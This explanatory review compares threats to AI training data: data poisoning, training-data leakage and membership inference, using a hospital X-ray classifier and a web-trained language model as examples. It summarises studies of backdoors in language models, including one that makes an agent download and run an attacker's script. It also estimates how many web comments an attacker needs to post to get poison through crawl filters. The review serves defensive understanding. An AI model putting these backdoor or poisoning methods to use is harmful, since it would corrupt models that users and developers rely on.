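# Threats to the data of AI systems: poisoning, privacy leakage and membership inference compared

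## The data pipeline and who can write to it or read from it

Machine learning means fitting a computer program, called the model, to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The examples shape what the model does, and traces of them stay in it after training. An attacker who can add or alter examples can change the model's behaviour, which is called data poisoning. An attacker who can put questions to the finished model, or open its files, can learn about the examples. Sometimes the attacker recovers a whole record (leakage), and sometimes learns only that a certain record was among the examples (membership inference).

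How vulnerable an AI system is to poisoning or privacy leakage depends on its data pipeline. The pipeline covers collection, filtering, labelling and training, and then the documents, prompts and logs of daily use. It is very different in a hospital than on the open web.

### A hospital's diagnostic classifier

A diagnostic classifier takes a medical image and returns a finding such as "pneumonia", usually with a score. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Boston hospital turned its own records into material for training such models. The dataset contains 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. The records were produced during ordinary care, without a model in mind. X-ray machines sent images to the hospital's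 picture archive, and radiologists dictated their reports into speech-recognition software.

The team then removed identifying information. They gave each patient a random number and a personal date shift, which moved the examinations into the 22nd century but kept their order. Software searched the pixels for printed names and dates and blacked them out. In a check of 2,238 reports, the automatic method had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, which the team deleted by hand. The dataset still contains each person's images, the radiologist's findings and the sequence of examinations, so an attack on a model trained on it could reveal information about individuals. Apart from removing identifiers and discarding a few pictures of other body parts, Johnson and colleagues did not filter the images. They kept images of badly positioned patients and would presumably have kept a skilfully altered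 image too.

A classifier also needs a label for every image. In *A Real-world Dataset and Benchmark For Foundation Model Adaptation*, the first labels came from medical trainees, blood tests or an existing model's predictions, and specialists with more than ten years' experience joined later. Labelling is more automatic in *Learning to diagnose common thorax diseases on chest radiographs from radiology reports*. A tool converts the text of each radiologist's report into labels, so anyone who can edit a report can change its labels.

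Quite a few people can change what the classifier will learn without touching the model's code. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, the people who document patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. The list describes who does what job, and the attack scenarios the paper builds on it are hypothetical. Outsiders may also get in. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in health-care language models, includes the injection of fabricated records into the message streams that link clinical systems.

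Data can be read at several points before any model exists. *Successes and challenges in extracting information from DICOM image databases* explains that hospital archives can automatically forward images to outside software that extracts and stores their descriptive data. The data may therefore be stored in more than one place. Debugging output and the logs of failed transfers can also contain unencrypted patient details, according to *SoK*.

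The pipeline can also keep running after the classifier goes into use. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes a system whose operators keep retraining it on data from its operation. A hospital that does this leaves its training set open to new entries for as long as the classifier runs.

### A language model trained on the web

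A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI released the data from every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so they make a good example. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion.

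Rules and small classifiers did this sorting because no staff could read billions of pages. Suppliers can also contribute data. The web data in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 245 billion raw pages, came partly from third-party providers. After the developers removed exact duplicates, 97 billion pages remained.

A page that passes the filters may appear more than once in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues scored pages for quality and repeated the best ones up to seven times in the training mix. Repetition helps attackers who poison the data, because the model trains on a high-scoring planted page several times. It also helps attackers who try to extract the data, because duplicated text is among the text that models reproduce most readily.

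Academic PDFs made up 13.6% of the tokens in that mix, and code from GitHub made up 6.9%. The team filtered the PDFs for personal data, based on whether each type of document is meant for the public. The filter keeps a conference paper that lists an author's name and employer, but removes a bank statement. It removed 4.9% of the PDFs it examined. The team filtered ordinary web pages for quality and language, but not for personal data.

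A shorter stage on 100 billion tokens followed pretraining, the first and largest stage. A little over half of that text was synthetic, meaning other models wrote it, sometimes by reworking Reddit posts or Wikipedia articles. A Reddit user can therefore influence the model indirectly, as can anyone who controls a model that generates training text.

Developers then fine-tuned the model on much smaller sets of example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with rewards. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), points out that developers may recruit many people to write and rate such examples. Each recruit can then write to a small dataset that the developer relies on heavily.

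Many organisations attach a retrieval store to the finished model. This is a searchable collection of documents, such as a company's files, from which the system fetches passages and puts them next to the user's question. This involves no training, so a new document can affect answers as soon as the store has indexed it. The store keeps each document word for word, whereas a trained model keeps at most fragments. Questions and answers may then go into logs, which the operator may use for the next round of fine-tuning.

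### Access, goals and knowledge

Write access is the ability to add or change data that the system will learn from or retrieve, and it comes in degrees. Vassilev and colleagues separate control over examples from control over their labels, because some poisoning attacks work even when every planted item is labeled correctly. A web author has roughly the first kind of control without the second, since they write the page but a developer decides how to label it.

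Read access is the ability to query the model, or to inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) or its stored data. Systems also differ in how much they return to a query. One hospital system might return only "pneumonia", while another adds a score such as 0.97, which gives an attacker more information. A language-model service may return plain text or add the probability of each token. A chatbot user whose conversations are used in later training has both read and write access, because the same session returns the model's output and adds to its training data.

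Security specialists sort the damage by the goal it violates.

- *Integrity* means that the system does what its operator intends. A classifier that overlooks tumours in one group of patients, because someone arranged it, has lost integrity.
- *Availability* means that users get timely and reliable service. Poisoning violates it when the model becomes so inaccurate that nobody can rely on it.
- *Confidentiality* means that restricted information stays with those entitled to it. As Vassilev and colleagues note, researchers in this field usually say "privacy" instead, and they include the secrecy of the model under that word.

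Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can access. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and has only the interface that any user has. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the settings and, in the strict definition, the training data. Knowing the training data would make a privacy attack pointless, so in work on membership inference "white-box" normally means knowing only the architecture and weights. Researchers study white-box attackers mostly to find the worst case, but such attackers are realistic wherever a developer publishes the weights. Grey-box attackers fall between the two. They may know the architecture but not the weights, or may hold data similar to the training set.

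### What each attack is

*Data poisoning* means adding or altering data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want the model to fail generally, to give wrong answers on a few chosen inputs, or to learn a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. To use a backdoor, the attacker must plant examples in the training data and later get the trigger into an input. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, warn that "poisoning" alone is too vague, since it may refer to pretraining text, ratings, a retrieval store or an agent's memory. A document planted in a retrieval store changes answers without changing the model, so the operator can undo the attack by deleting the document, whereas deleting a training example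 has no effect on a model that has already learned from it.

*Extraction* means recovering training data from a generative model's outputs. It depends on memorisation, in which the model stores particular examples as well as the general patterns in them. The attacker has to query the model, often a great many times.

*Reconstruction* is the recovery of a training record from a model's parameters, updates or answers. It can apply even to a classifier, which never outputs its training data. Some demonstrations assume a strong attacker. In one that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the attacker knows every training record except the target. Model inversion, a related technique, produces a typical member of a class, such as an average-looking face for one name, rather than an actual record.

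In *attribute inference*, an attacker who knows part of a person's record uses the model to work out another part. For example, an attacker who knows a person's age and sex might work out their genotype.

*Property inference* attacks try to learn facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients from one demographic group. The victim is usually the dataset's owner. Kiribuchi and colleagues list only attacks that use the model's internals, but Vassilev and colleagues also cite attacks that work from queries, in some cases using only the predicted labels. Kiribuchi and colleagues' guide summarises selected demonstrations and does not present them as limits, so it is safer to assume that query access is enough.

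An attacker needs none of these privacy attacks if the data is already accessible. A badly configured retrieval system may give users documents they are not authorised to see, however little the model has memorised. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that any privacy test must specify where the data is held, because a defence against memorisation does not protect a data store with loose permissions.

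### Why membership inference gets separate treatment

*Membership inference* is a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The attacker must already have the record, and the result is only a yes or no. Researchers define success through a game in which a challenger trains a model and the attacker, given a record and access to the model, says whether the record was used in training. A guess is easy to mark right or wrong, whereas judging extraction requires deciding how close a match must be to count.

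Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, is also a good way to measure other leakage. If an attacker who has the complete record cannot tell whether the model was trained on it, an attacker without the record is unlikely to extract it from the model. The reverse does not hold, since a model may respond very slightly differently to a record it was trained on and still never reproduce a word of it. Attackers can also have a language model generate many passages and then use a membership test to pick out those that are probably real training text.

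Membership in a dataset can also be sensitive in itself. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, and Kiribuchi and colleagues that of a model trained on the records of people who defaulted on loans. Everyone in such a dataset has the disease or has defaulted, so showing that a person is in it reveals that fact about them. How much membership reveals depends on how people were selected for the dataset. The people in the Boston X-ray data had a chest X-ray in one hospital's emergency department, which is private but less sensitive. The presence of a public web page in training data may matter only to the page's owner. For Olmo 3, there is little to infer, because the institute published its training mix and anyone can look the page up.

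### Stages and threats side by side

This comparison excludes attacks that don't target data. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that fools a finished model, such as an altered stop sign that a car's vision system misclassifies as a speed limit sign. In model extraction, an attacker steals the model by querying it. This harms the developer, although the attacker can then use the copy for white-box attacks on the training data. The comparison also excludes ordinary data errors because nobody chose them for their effect, even though a mislabelled X-ray can do the same harm as a poisoned one.

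| Pipeline stage | Threat | Access needed | Goal violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Poisoning | Write: a web page that a crawler will fetch, or an entry in a hospital system | Integrity or availability |
| Collection | Leakage from storage | Read: the raw archive or its copies | Confidentiality |
| Filtering | Poisoning | Write: the filter rules, or the examples behind a quality classifier | Integrity or availability |
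| Filtering | Leakage from storage | Read: transfer and debugging logs | Confidentiality |
| Labelling | Poisoning | Write: labels, or the reports that software turns into labels | Integrity or availability |
| Pretraining, or a classifier's main training run | Extraction (generative models) | Read: queries | Confidentiality |
| Same | Reconstruction | Read: weights or updates, sometimes answers alone | Confidentiality |
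| Same | Attribute inference | Read: queries or weights, plus part of the record | Confidentiality |
| Same | Property inference | Read: queries or weights | Confidentiality |
| Same | Membership inference | Read: queries, plus the candidate record | Confidentiality |
| Fine-tuning | Poisoning | Write: example answers, ratings or user feedback | Integrity or availability |
| Fine-tuning | All five attacks listed for pretraining | Read: as for pretraining | Confidentiality |
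| Retrieval | Planted documents | Write: any file or page that the store indexes | Integrity or availability |
| Retrieval | Leakage, membership inference | Read: queries to the system, or the store itself | Confidentiality |
| Prompts and logs | Poisoning | Write: a user's own inputs, if the operator trains on them | Integrity or availability |
| Prompts and logs | Leakage from storage | Read: staff access to logs, or memory that users share | Confidentiality |

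## How poisoned data changes a model

Training treats a poisoned example like any other. It adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the example's answer more likely for that input and similar ones. The attacker's gain depends on how many inputs the poisoned examples affect and whether training on clean examples counteracts the changes.

### Kinds of poisoning

In *availability poisoning*, the attacker tries to make the model fail in general, for example by swapping labels at random in a hospital's records until the X-ray classifier is wrong so often that radiologists stop using it. In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker tries to make the classifier fail on a few chosen inputs, such as one patient's scans, without altering those scans. In *backdoor poisoning*, the attacker trains the classifier to fail when an image contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner, and can then decide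 case by case when it fails by adding the mark.

Each of these attacks is easier if the attacker controls the labels. To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts the mark on X-rays that show pneumonia and labels them "healthy". Anyone who checks the labels against the images may notice, so some attackers use *clean-label* poisoning, where every label is correct. For a targeted attack, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of an image of healthy lungs until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the target scan. A radiologist still sees healthy lungs and labels the image "healthy". Training on it then makes the model more likely to label scans with similar representations "healthy", including the target. For a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the mark only on images of healthy lungs, often after distorting their natural features so that the mark is the easiest feature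 to learn from. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned data or more knowledge of the model.

Labels matter less in language-model pretraining. A developer may label a web page by quality or topic, but the correct answer at each training step is the next token on the page, so the page's author chooses both the input and the answer. Planted text can also make a model more likely to state a false claim when asked about a certain subject, which is like targeted poisoning with a whole topic as the target.

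### The attacker's problem

Researchers often write poisoning as a two-level optimisation:

$$\min_{D_p} \; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \Big[ \sum_{z \in D_c} \ell(\theta, z) + \sum_{z \in D_p} \ell(\theta, z) \Big]$$

Here $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly a model with those weights predicts example $z$. The trainer solves the inner problem by finding the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the total loss. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing poison, within some budget, that gives the trained model a low attacker's loss $A$, which means the model does what the attacker wants. A covert attacker adds to $A$ the condition that the model behave normally otherwise.

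An attacker targeting a small classifier can estimate how changing one poisoned example would move the trained weights, and use that estimate to improve the poison step by step. For a large language model, testing each version of the poison requires a full pretraining run. The attacks on language models described below therefore use a simple method of planting many documents that repeat one association.

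The two sums in the brackets explain why this recipe works. If the trigger appears in no clean document, nothing in the clean sum penalises the attacker's behaviour after the trigger, and every poisoned document reinforces it. The updates from the poisoned documents all point in the same direction, so they add up. A model with enough parameters can lower both sums at once by following the clean data on ordinary inputs and the poison when the trigger is present, so its ordinary performance hardly suffers.

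The same reasoning suggests that the size of the corpus should matter little, because even if only one document in a million is poisoned, all the documents that contain the trigger are poisoned.

### Count against rate

Earlier pretraining experiments usually poisoned a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a corpus of 260 billion, and more for a larger corpus. If attacks do require a fixed percentage, the amount of clean text in their training data protects large models.

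Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They randomly scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

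The team then had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output. Perplexity is high when the tokens of a text are improbable, as in gibberish. If the trigger raised it by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

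"Near-constant" is a fair but rough description. Anthropic, an AI developer whose researchers took part in the study, has published the training curves. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared last and remained weakest in the 600-million-parameter model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more in the larger models. With 500 documents, the curves overlapped.

Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. It took more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples that training processes in one step. The team suspects that a model needs to train on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps, which is consistent with the idea that small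 updates add up.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking string.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. When they continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Their largest model is small by current standards. The pretraining experiments covered only simple behaviours, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or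 bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish. The experiments also start with the poison already in the training set, so they don't measure how often a planted page ends up there.

### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these gaps by studying a more harmful behaviour and whether it survives later training. They built agents that answer a user's request by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so the same backdoor can be used for many different attacks.

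The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. All the later training was clean. It used example answers first, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker must later smuggle into something that the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. This table gives the attack success rate at the end of all training:

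| Trigger | 0.6B parameters | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures are Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of the agent's 32 runs on it contained the malicious command. The team chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It also produces much larger numbers than a single run would. If every run had an independent 2% chance of success, 48% of prompts would count as successes.

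The poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of single runs on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks. Over 32 runs per prompt, the command could appear at least once for nearly 2% of prompts. This is close to the smallest model's 2.1% with the rare string, so comparing the two needs care. The results for file paths are far above this background rate, and unpoisoned models never produced the command.

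Clean training after pretraining did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the models act on it far more often. The base models rarely ran the command because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After training on clean example answers, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command 92.0% of the time when triggered with file paths, and after the two remaining stages the rates were 91.3% and 92.7%. Paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data worked as well as those that had, so the models had learned a general pattern.

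Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After all training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time on command-line tasks, compared with 64.6% for the clean model.

The paper is weaker evidence about small amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, for the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string. The agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, but this was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%. Chance affects these results a good deal. At the full 0.1% rate, one run reached 20.0%, while the average of three was 10.5%. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 with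 which Souly and colleagues reliably made models produce gibberish. Finding that one behaviour needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents is therefore little help in predicting how many another behaviour needs.

### Planted opinions and medical falsehoods

Clean data is more likely to correct a planted opinion than a backdoor, because it seldom contains the backdoor's trigger but often covers the things ordinary users ask about. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied planted opinions in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their poison favoured one company over a competitor, such as one aircraft manufacturer over another. They then swapped the two names in held-out statements of the same kind and measured how often the model gave the higher probability to the version that suited the attacker.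 Clean models did so between 51% and 57% of the time.

Before instruction tuning, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in a model's score much better than the poison rate does, even without a trigger. At a rate of 0.1%, the score of the base models rose by 19 to 21 points at every size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. Larger models had more training data, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so they also received more poison at the same rate, and the gap alone doesn't show that they are more vulnerable. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, they rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points.

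Instruction tuning, a short course of training on clean example conversations, reduced the shift. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, about 40% of the original, while the two largest kept 0.9 and 2.6 points, less than 15%. Each score is based on only twenty held-out statements per pair of companies, so a difference of a point or two between large models means little, but the fall from about 20 points is much clearer.

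False medical claims are a more dangerous kind of planted belief. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They planted misinformation about some medical concepts and kept others as controls. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions rose by 4.8% when the model was given adversarial prompts, but its scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

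The overall poisoning rate probably understates how concentrated an attack can be on a single topic. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often each concept occurs in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, while names of specific medications are among the rarest. A modest number of planted articles could therefore make up a large share of the training text about a rarely mentioned drug.

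### General degradation

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of poisoned and clean models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and compared their perplexity on clean text. With $r$ for the poison rate and $P$ for perplexity, the damage approximately followed a power law:

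$$\Delta(r) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(r)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,r^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ measures how quickly the damage grows with the poisoning rate $r$. Doubling the rate doubles the damage if $a$ is 1 and quadruples it if $a$ is 2. The simplest theory predicts that $a$ is 2. It assumes that a model that has finished training on clean data is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $r$, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance.

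The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth theory of this sort cannot generally produce them. They propose that rare, extreme examples contain much of what there is to learn. A training method that limits the influence of such examples lets in less poison but also loses clean information. In a simplified regression model, the best compromise gives an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ if the number of parameters grows in step with the data, or $2-2/q$ if data is plentiful, where $q$ is smaller when extreme examples are more common. For $q=2$ the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poison to a quarter would halve the damage in the first case and quarter it in the second. These results are exact for the regression model, but applying them to language models depends on assumptions that Halder and colleagues call modelling hypotheses.

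Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the backdoor studies because they wanted damage large enough to measure. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish fails with 100 poisoned documents and works with 250, regardless of how much clean text is in the training data. General degradation has no such threshold, and it shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison. An attacker with a few hundred pages can therefore hope to plant a backdoor in a large model, but not to seriously degrade its general performance.

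### Are larger models more vulnerable?

The answer depends on the attack, and on what an experiment holds fixed while the model grows.

| Experiment | Attack | Fixed as size grows | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish backdoor in base models | Poison count | About the same |
| Hu and colleagues | Command backdoor after clean training | Count and rate | Stronger |
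| Graf and colleagues | Opinion in base models | Rate | Same at 0.1%, stronger at 0.001% |
| Graf and colleagues | Opinion after instruction tuning | Rate | Weaker at 0.1%, no clear trend at 0.001% |
| Halder and colleagues | General degradation | Rate | Higher and steeper damage curve |

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier to carry out as models grow, because a larger training set offers more places to plant text while the attacker still needs about the same number of documents. The gibberish backdoor itself was about equally strong at all model sizes.

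Only Hu and colleagues found that the poison's effect clearly grew stronger with model size when both the amount and the share of poison were held constant. They suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. However, their small models trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and their large ones on about 25, so size was not the only difference.

The contrast with Graf and colleagues' results probably arises because later training on clean conversations affects planted opinions more than backdoors. These conversations teach a model to answer ordinary questions, including comparisons between companies, and a larger model may learn this more thoroughly. Few of them contain the backdoor's trigger, so they do little to remove the model's response to it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. The two teams also used different training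 data and measures, and their model sizes barely overlap. On present evidence, it is reasonable to assume that larger models are more vulnerable to backdoors with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, but not that they are more vulnerable to planted opinions.

For general degradation, whether a larger model suffers more damage than a smaller one depends on the poison rate. Halder and colleagues found that both $C$ and $a$ increase with model size. A larger $C$ means more damage at high rates, but a larger $a$ makes the damage fall faster as the rate drops, so the curves for a small and a large model must cross at some rate.

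### Detection and repair

*Data sanitisation* removes suspicious examples before training. Typical filters flag images unlike the rest of their class, labels that differ from those of similar examples, or text to which a language model assigns a low probability. They work best on crude poison such as random labels and gibberish.

Filtering is difficult when an attack needs only a few poisoned documents. If a filter catches 90% of them, an attacker who needs 250 in the corpus can plant 2,500. A stricter filter can also discard more clean documents by mistake, and losing 1% of the 9.7 billion web documents left in Olmo 3's pipeline would remove 97 million. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, and their file-path trigger contained no unusual string for a filter to catch. Souly and colleagues also describe an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give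 a particular response to a prompt, even though neither the prompt nor the response appears in the training data.

Anthropic nevertheless regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must commit to the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This helps only if the defender has some idea what to look for. Capability tests don't help, as the command backdoor and the medical study both show.

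Sometimes checking the outputs is easier. Alber and colleagues compared a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. According to the review, this caught 91.9% of the harmful statements. The method requires a trusted reference, which exists for drug interactions but not for most opinions. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent can do by isolating it from the rest of the computer, giving it few permissions, and requiring a person to confirm risky commands. These controls don't depend on finding the trigger, but they don't prevent false statements.

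*Trigger reconstruction* starts from the finished model. For each label an image classifier can assign, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model give any image that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the change is probably a trigger. The defender can then add it to clean images, keep their correct labels, and retrain the model to ignore it. This works best with a short list of labels and a small, fixed trigger. A language model can produce practically any text, so the defender would have to guess the harmful behaviour before searching for what sets it off. A trigger made up of a whole family of normal file paths is even harder to recognise.

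A defender who has no trigger to train against can only continue training the model on clean data. This training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor and largely removed the planted opinions from the bigger models, but the command backdoor survived three stages of it.

*Certified defences by partitioning* limit the damage from poisoned examples without having to find them. The developer divides the training data into many separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. Each planted example falls into one part, so it can corrupt only one model. Suppose 700 models vote "pneumonia" and 200 vote "healthy". Corrupting one model can move one vote from "pneumonia" to "healthy", so an attacker needs 250 planted examples just to force a tie. This guarantee holds whatever those examples contain. Differential privacy offers a related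 guarantee by bounding the influence of any single record.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only a small fraction of it. A 260-billion-token corpus split into 1,000 parts leaves 260 million tokens for each model, enough for 13 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Voting also works better for a diagnosis than for a paragraph of free text, because two good paragraphs rarely match word for word. The guarantee is based on the number of poisoned examples present when the data is divided, so it weakens if developers have already used a model to rewrite web pages into new training text. One planted page may have become several documents that end up in different parts.

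## How likely planted data is to reach training

To poison a model, an outside attacker must first get data into its training set. A comment submitted to a web page must appear there, be included in the text a developer extracts from the page, and pass the developer's filters. The chance that it reaches training is the product of the probabilities of passing each step, given that it passed the earlier ones.

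### From a web comment to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated these probabilities for public comments, using an analysis they call HalfLife:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts text}) \times P(\text{extracted} \mid \text{accepted}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{extracted})$$

For the first factor, they searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them.

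For the second, they used saved pages rather than posting on live sites. They replaced the comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the program that Olmo 3's developers used to turn web pages into plain text. The planted comment remained in 71.9% of cases.

The third factor comes from Olmo 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and similar features kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% of the original pages.

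Multiplying 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055 gives about 0.0013, or 0.13%. The gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Most of those attempts would end immediately because the page has no comments. An attacker who skipped such pages would need to post on only about 6,500. But a page can show comments without letting a stranger add one. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that required no account. An attacker who could use only those pages would have to search more than 800,000 pages, but would still need to post only about 6,500 comments.

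The estimate does not account for spam protection, which may block a comment, or for moderators, who may delete it before the crawler arrives. It also relies on a sample of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, and the crawler may not return to them.

### How far the estimate could be off

A tenfold error in any factor changes the estimate of 190,000 pages tenfold. If only 0.34% of pages accept text, the attacker has to try 1.9 million pages. If the filters keep 55% of the extracted pages, 19,000 are enough. The extraction factor is already 71.9%, so raising it to 100% would only reduce the estimate to about 140,000.

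The filtering factor is the most likely to be far off for another developer, because Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the same collection of poisoned text through three public pipelines, which kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of it.

Better wording seems to do little to help an attacker's comments get past the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed, but survival didn't significantly improve. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a short comment mostly passes or fails with the text around it.

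The target of 250 may also be too low for comments. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. The same number of comments would contain only about 3% as much text, and neither team tested whether that is enough. Planting opinions takes more than 250 comments. In the small models described earlier, just under 300,000 poisoned tokens shifted the preference score by about ten points. An attacker would need about 6,000 surviving comments to supply that many tokens, and would have to try about 4.5 million pages to get them.

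### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that text in advertisements doesn't get through the extraction step, so paying to place it on thousands of sites at once makes practically no difference. They examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements, mostly because the advertisement loads only when a browser opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but in separate frames whose text doesn't become part of the page. The little text that did become part of it came from the advertising software, not from advertisers.

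After filtering, some developers have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 260 to 310 poisoned pages for each type of poison. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of the pages. A trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

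With rewriting as a fourth factor, an attacker would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000 to plant the gibberish backdoor, and about 6.9 million instead of 4.5 million to plant an opinion. Planted opinions thus survive rewriting much better than backdoors, but later clean training largely removed them from the larger models. The test used only one rewriting model and one set of instructions. A developer who trains on the original pages as well as the rewritten ones loses the protection.

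### Poisoned text in real web crawls

HalfLife is a simulation, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied tools that opponents of AI have put online. One of these, Poison Fountain, lets website owners send crawlers text and code that reads well but contains deliberate errors. Others are crawler traps, which generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time.

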